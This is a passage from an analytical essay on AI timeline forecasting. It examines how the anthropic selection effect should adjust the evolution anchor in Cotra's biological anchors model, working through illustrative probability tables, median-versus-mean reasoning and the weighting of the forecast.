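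Five of them were each invented five times. These include *attention*, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than others; *normalisation*, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range; and *gating*, which controls how much of a signal passes through. Spiro then applied a stricter rule, counting two inventions as separate only if they shared no authors and came from different areas of application. Attention, normalisation and gating still had four inventions each. Those for attention came from language, images, video and systems that combine several kinds of input.

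This rule does not establish independence, because machine learning researchers routinely read work from other areas. A group that brings attention into image recognition after reading about it in a language paper has copied a success, like the operator who copies life from one simulated planet to another. Crows and octopuses could not copy each other in this way. Spiro acknowledges the problem and describes the counts as upper limits. A better count would require checking each case for citations, shared conferences and dates, and looking for pairs of groups that arrived at the same idea before either had published.

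The list also has a selection problem. It includes only components that were invented at least three times, so we can't use it to estimate what share of important components were invented only once. It would leave out any component so hard to find that it was invented only once or twice, as well as any that nobody has found yet.

Whether the inventions were independent matters little for the anchor. Spiro estimates that there are about 20 major research groups. If each had spent 12 years searching for the attention mechanism, the total would be 240 group-years. Four independent inventions would then imply one invention per 60 group-years, and one invention with three copies would imply one per 240. These estimates differ by a factor of four, but both are far from the values of q that would threaten the anchor.

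Even a single invention by engineers is better evidence of how hard something is to find than a single success by evolution. If the attention mechanism had been extraordinarily hard to find, we would still be here to see that machine learning researchers had failed to find it. The selection effect that prevents us from learning much from the evolution of human intelligence therefore doesn't apply.

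Spiro also tries to measure the advantage of directed search. He compiled 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In these experiments, researchers remove or change one part of a network and see how its performance changes. In the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, performance fell in 68%, stayed about the same in 19% and rose in 13%. Spiro compares that 13% with the 1–6% of mutations that are beneficial in a set of organisms, and takes the difference as a measure of how much engineers gain from their knowledge.

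That conclusion is doubtful. Researchers usually run ablations to show that each part of a finished design is useful, so the results are not a sample of the ideas engineers try while searching for a better design. If removing a part improves performance, including it did not show foresight.

The 13% may also be an artefact of how Spiro collected the data. He selected 140 experiments by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795. All of the hand-picked experiments removed a component, and none of them improved performance. Since 13% of all 568 removals did, the share among those extracted by the language model must be about 17%. Spiro attributes the difference between the two sets to substitutions of one component for another, which appear only in the language model's set. But the 568 removals include no substitutions, so substitutions can't explain the gap among removals. Sign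 errors are one possible explanation. On some measures, such as error rates, a lower score is better, so a harmful removal would look beneficial if the sign weren't reversed.

Finally, Spiro counts 125 named architectures up to 2024 and fits a curve that levels off at about 142, which would mean the field has nearly run out of new ones. But a running total tends to fit a smooth curve well whatever causes it, and the count depends on which designs researchers thought worth naming. If the levelling off is real, engineers may have found most of the designs that work, or they may have settled on one successful family, the transformers behind today's language models, and stopped looking elsewhere. In the same way, a first kind of nervous system might keep better kinds from evolving.

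## How should a forecaster set the multiplier?

The multiplier could be enormous if workable designs are scarce, but it is 1 if engineers can bypass whatever made intelligence rare. Nobody knows which is true, so a forecaster has to assign a probability to each possibility.

Cotra's account of the anchor suggests that the forecaster should estimate how much computation researchers would need to train a transformative model. She told Daniel Filan, in an interview about the forecast, that evolution searched over many possible minds to find the algorithm by which a baby learns, and that engineers might have to repeat all of that work. But her forecast depends on a weaker claim, which Ahuja and Schmidt quote. She thinks it likely that researchers could train a transformative model within a few years of trying, using the algorithms of 2020 and an amount of computation somewhere between a human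 lifetime's and evolution's. Because this claim is about what researchers can do, the fraction of planets on which intelligence evolves, whether one in 10^20 or half, doesn't settle whether it is true.

### A procedure

1. List the steps toward human intelligence that might have been improbable.
2. Cross out the steps that an AI design doesn't need.
3. For each remaining step, list the possible reasons it was rare, and divide 100% of your belief among them.
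4. For each reason, estimate how much computation one trial takes (c) and the chance that it succeeds (q). The expected cost is c/q.
5. Add up the costs of the steps for each combination of reasons.
6. Divide each total by 10^41 FLOP. If the result is below 1, use 1, because the limit already covers the cost.

The output is a set of multipliers, each with a probability.

The second stage excludes life, photosynthesis, complex cells and many-celled bodies. Shulman considers what remains, given that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent. Either human-level intelligence evolves easily once animals have nervous systems, or it required luck at one of the two steps left for the forecaster to consider: the evolution of the brain architecture of these animals' common ancestor, or the advance from abilities like theirs to ours.

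The next table gives illustrative numbers for a forecaster who has the same beliefs about both steps. Each trial is assumed to take 10^30 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's median estimate for the lifetime anchor. The figure is this high because the evolution anchor matters only if the anchors with lower compute estimates are wrong, and one of them would probably have been right if trials took little compute.

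| Reason the step was rare | Belief | q | Expected cost (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wasn't, or the environment or weak selection held it back | 60% | 10^-6 | 10^36 | 1 |
| It needed an unlikely combination of mutations | 24% | 10^-9 | 10^39 | 1 |
| Workable designs are scarce, but engineers have some clues | 11% | 10^-14 | 10^44 | 10^3 |
| Workable designs are scarce, and engineers have no clues | 5% | 10^-21 or less | 10^51 or more | 10^10 or more |

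Each step has an 84% chance of needing no more compute than the anchor. If the two steps are independent, the chance that this holds for both is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%. The chance that at least one step falls in the last row is about 10%, which leaves about 20% for a multiplier of 10^3. Adding the compute for the two steps makes little difference, because the total is at most twice the larger requirement. For example, two steps at 10^44 FLOP each need 2 × 10^44 FLOP.

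The steps may not be independent, though. Someone who learned that workable designs were scarce for one step would probably think it more likely that they were scarce for the other. If the same reason always applied to both steps, the probabilities would stay at 84%, 11% and 5%.

We have hardly any evidence about q for scarce designs, so the last two rows are mostly judgement. Since 1/q already includes failed trials, the forecaster shouldn't also multiply it by the four- to tenfold overhead for experiments at AI companies.

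Published estimates of the multiplier usually come without probabilities. Ahuja and Schmidt turn Erdil's argument into a range from 10^41 FLOP, if the abilities that matter all evolved recently, up to 10^47 FLOP if they did not. A forecaster who thinks it 60% likely that they did should put 60% on no increase and spread the other 40% over factors of up to a million. That is still pessimistic for anyone who expects engineers to direct their search, because Erdil's figures are for a blind rerun of evolution.

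### Why 1/p is usually too large

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil first proposed applying the naive correction to the whole anchor and worried that this would make the estimate worthless.

The procedure avoids this by separating the causes of the low probability. Suppose p is 10^-12, the product of a one-in-a-million chance that life begins, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the planet stays suitable, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that evolution finds the right brain architecture. (The anchor's p starts from planets that already have life, but people who infer p from the emptiness of the universe often include the chance that life begins.) Multiplying the anchor by 1/p gives 10^53 FLOP. Engineers only have to find the architecture, so the correction should be at most a factor of a thousand, which gives 10^44 FLOP. The correction would be smaller still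 if engineers search better than evolution did.

### The median and the mean

With a 70% chance of no increase, a 20% chance of 10^3 and a 10% chance of 10^10, the median multiplier is 1. The mean is

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 10^3 + 0.1 × 10^10 ≈ 10^9

Almost all of the mean comes from the last term. If the forecaster changed the extreme multiplier from 10^10 to 10^20, the mean would rise from 10^9 to 10^19 while the median stayed at 1. The forecaster has no good evidence for choosing between these two multipliers, so the mean mostly reflects an arbitrary guess.

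Averaging the exponents gives a less extreme result of 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 40. But this also depends on the guess for the extreme multiplier. Raising that guess from 10^10 to 10^20 increases the result to 2.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 400.

The mean would matter to someone who had to pay for the search whatever it cost, but a forecaster of dates needs the probability, for each year, that a developer can afford enough computation. If the anchor is exactly 10^41 FLOP before any correction, the example gives a 70% chance that 10^41 FLOP is enough and a 90% chance that 10^44 is. In the remaining 10% of cases, the search needs at least 10^51. If nobody can afford 10^51 FLOP this century, the forecast for this century is the same whether the true figure is 10^51 or 10^1041.

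So a forecast of dates needs the whole distribution, but if only one number is available, the median is much less misleading than the mean. The median doesn't show the 30% chance that the anchor is too low, which matters to someone who uses the anchor as a limit. Karnofsky prefers to use Cotra's method this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He finds it useful for this purpose even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard.

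### How much does the overall forecast change?

Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast. A 10% chance of an extreme multiplier therefore moves one percentage point of the forecast's total probability (10% of 10%) to unattainable amounts of compute. The 20% chance of a factor of 10^3 moves another two points to later dates.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's model gave about a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The extreme multiplier could lower either figure by at most one percentage point, and probably by less, because some of the evolution anchor's weight already fell after 2100.

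How many years the two points are delayed depends on how fast effective computation grows through more hardware and better algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that forecasters following Cotra's approach expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Growth by a factor of 10^3 takes 5.4 years at the slower rate and 2.9 at the faster one. A factor of 10^10 would take 18 or 10 years, but neither rate is likely to last that long. Cotra assumed that spending would level off at 1% of the largest economy's output and that the price of computation would fall by only about six more orders of magnitude.

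Other parts of the forecast matter much more. According to the same retrospective, a later version of the model had a median date of 2043, which moved to 2030 when an analyst replaced its assumed growth rates with measured ones. Dropping every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that has to plan over hours or days, barely changed the estimates.

The multiplier matters to people who give the evolution anchor a lot of weight. Cotra told Filan that assigning the weights was the most subjective part of her work. Most of the criticism she received was about those weights, some of it from people who thought that anything less than evolution's computation probably wouldn't work. The table shows how many percentage points of a forecast an extreme multiplier puts out of reach.

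| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% chance of an extreme multiplier | 50% chance of an extreme multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Hobbhahn) | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10% (Cotra) | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 |

Cotra had a practical reason to worry less about the high end of the compute estimates. She told Filan that her employer was most interested in whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, because the answer would change what it funded. A correction for luck affects the chance of very late arrival but has almost no effect on the chance of arrival within that period.

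### Counting luck twice

Cotra also reserved 10% of her forecast for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. That 10% includes the case where evolution was so lucky that 10^41 FLOP is far too little.

A forecaster who adds an extreme multiplier to the evolution anchor and leaves the reserve unchanged raises the total chance of an unreachable requirement from 10% to 11%. This is correct only if the original 10% did not already allow for luck. If it did, the forecaster should cut the reserve to 9% or leave the evolution anchor uncorrected. Counting luck twice causes an error of only one point here, but the error grows with the weight on the evolution anchor and would be five points at a weight of 50%.

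Forecasters may do better to account for extreme luck in the reserve than in the multiplier. People trust 10^41 FLOP as a limit partly because evolution succeeded with that much, and the whole forecast relies on that limit, including the 90% of it that is not on the evolution anchor. Someone who decides that evolution's success is weak evidence has less reason to keep the reserve as low as 10%. How far to raise it depends on the other evidence that engineers will need less than 10^41 FLOP, such as the progress of machine learning.

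### Crediting engineers with skill only once

It is inconsistent for a forecaster to set the multiplier to 1 on the grounds that engineers can avoid evolution's bad environments and dead ends, and then estimate that they will need 10^41 FLOP. That estimate assumes that engineers are clever enough to remove the luck but must still match the computation done by every nematode that ever lived.

Forecasters have two consistent options. Those who think engineers can only repeat natural selection should keep the 10^41 FLOP and apply the multipliers for a blind rerun, which range from about a hundred to astronomical numbers. Those who think engineers can direct the search should use the expected compute for that search, even if it is below the anchor. In the example, the most likely reasons give figures of 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP. Replacing 10^41 with these figures would move most of the evolution anchor's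 share of the forecast earlier, while the possibility that intelligence evolved by luck would move a smaller part later.

A commenter on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* says Cotra could have divided the evolution anchor by a factor for how much more efficiently engineers search, but sees her anchors as separate hypotheses rather than as estimates that take everything into account. On that reading, the evolution anchor describes a world in which engineers' skill reduces the required compute very little, and the chance of a larger reduction is reflected in the weight on the anchors that require less compute. A forecaster who follows this reading shouldn't also reduce the evolution anchor.

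Using 10^41 as an upper limit avoids this inconsistency, because a limit can be far above the computation actually needed and still be sound. That is why the procedure's last step replaces any result below 1 with 1. Shulman and Bostrom point out that enough optimism about programmers would make the argument from evolution unnecessary. Someone sure that programmers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution wouldn't need evolution's success as a reason to expect AI.

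### Do good and bad luck cancel out?

A commenter on Erdil's post suggested that evolution might equally have been unlucky, and guessed a 10% chance that the anchor should be ten times higher and a 10% chance that it should be ten times lower. That would widen the estimate without moving its centre.

Tenfold good luck is much more likely than tenfold bad luck, even before we consider the selection effect. Suppose a single event has the same chance of happening every year. The chance that it takes less than a tenth of the average wait is 1 − e^-0.1, or about 10%. The chance that it takes more than ten times the average wait is e^-10, or about one in 22,000. So the commenter's guess is about right for good luck and far too high for bad luck.

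The selection effect makes the difference larger. If the average wait is a thousand times as long as a planet stays habitable, intelligence can evolve only on planets where it takes less than a thousandth of the average time, so all observers live on lucky planets. Observers can have had bad luck only if the average wait is shorter than the habitable period, and even then it is rarely large, whereas their good luck has no such limit.

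Another participant replied that the emptiness of the universe suggests evolution was very lucky at least once, though perhaps only at an early step such as the origin of life, unless the main obstacle to spreading through space is still ahead of us.

### What the anthropic assumption changes

The forecaster's anthropic assumption can reduce the probability of an extreme multiplier from 10% to almost nothing. Suppose the 70%, 20% and 10% are the forecaster's beliefs before treating human existence as evidence. Suppose also that engineers search no better than evolution, so the multipliers of 10^3 and 10^10 correspond to p = 10^-3 and p = 10^-10, and that p is close to 1 in the remaining case.

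The Self-Sampling Assumption leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Self-Indication Assumption multiplies each probability by the relative number of observers, which here is proportional to p. After rescaling, the probability of no increase is 99.97%, the probability of an increase by a factor of 10^3 is 0.03%, and the probability of an increase by a factor of 10^10 is about one in 70 billion.

A forecaster who is undecided between the two assumptions could average the results. With equal weights, this gives 85% for no increase, 10% for 10^3 and 5% for 10^10. The share of the forecast that the multiplier moves out of reach falls from one percentage point to half a point. The mean multiplier also halves, to 5 × 10^8, but that is still large enough to dominate any calculation that uses it, which is another reason not to use the mean.

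Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the result depends heavily on the forecaster's starting beliefs. A forecaster who spread their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^-20 would give a 50% chance to a p below 10^-10. There is no biological basis for choosing where the range should end, and extending it to 10^-1000 would raise that chance to 99%.

Forecasters can do better by asking where in evolution luck could have been needed. Shulman and Bostrom find that the evolutionary record is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but rules out many of the ways this could be true. They conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution either not at all or only moderately, depending on how the anthropic dispute is settled. A forecaster who accepts this should believe in a small p only as far as the remaining ways are plausible, rather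 than spreading belief over an arbitrary range.

### If the forecaster thinks designs are scarce

Someone who is convinced that workable designs are scarce can use the same table with different beliefs. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Reason the step was rare | Earlier forecaster | Forecaster who expects scarce designs |
|---|---|---|
| It wasn't, or the environment or weak selection held it back | 60% | 20% |
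| It needed an unlikely combination of mutations | 24% | 10% |
| Scarce designs, with some clues | 11% | 30% |
| Scarce designs, with no clues | 5% | 40% |

If the same reason applies to both steps, this forecaster has a 30% chance of no increase, a 30% chance of 10^3 and a 40% chance of 10^10 or more, so the median is 10^3. If the steps are independent, the chances become 9%, 27% and 64%, and the median is at least 10^10. It is more natural to assume a shared reason, because the forecaster's belief is about designs for intelligence in general.

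With Cotra's weights, a forecaster who gives a 40% chance to an extreme multiplier moves four points of the forecast. But this forecaster should also question the other anchors. The three neural network anchors together have 65% of the weight, and they rest on the assumption that a large enough network of a familiar kind will work. Moving 20 of those 65 points to the reserve would raise it from 10% to 30%, an effect five times as large as the multiplier's. A 30% reserve is slightly above the 25% that Cotra could see a case for.

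The strongest evidence against such a large shift is that networks of a familiar kind have kept improving as they have grown. To justify the shift, the forecaster would have to name an ability that these networks still lack and explain why more computation or a modest search wouldn't supply it. One possible explanation comes from Jennifer Lin, who thinks, in a criticism that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, that evolution searched a much larger space of architectures than the algorithms of 2020 allow. For example, brains combine signals that flow forward and back, and their structure changes during an animal's life.

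If every workable design lies outside the space that engineers are searching, q is zero and no multiplier is large enough. The forecaster should put this possibility in the reserve, not in the table. Even in this case, AI won't necessarily arrive late, because engineers could start searching a different space. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose criticism Ahuja and Schmidt also summarise, expects new kinds of algorithm to make AI arrive much sooner than Cotra's anchors suggest.
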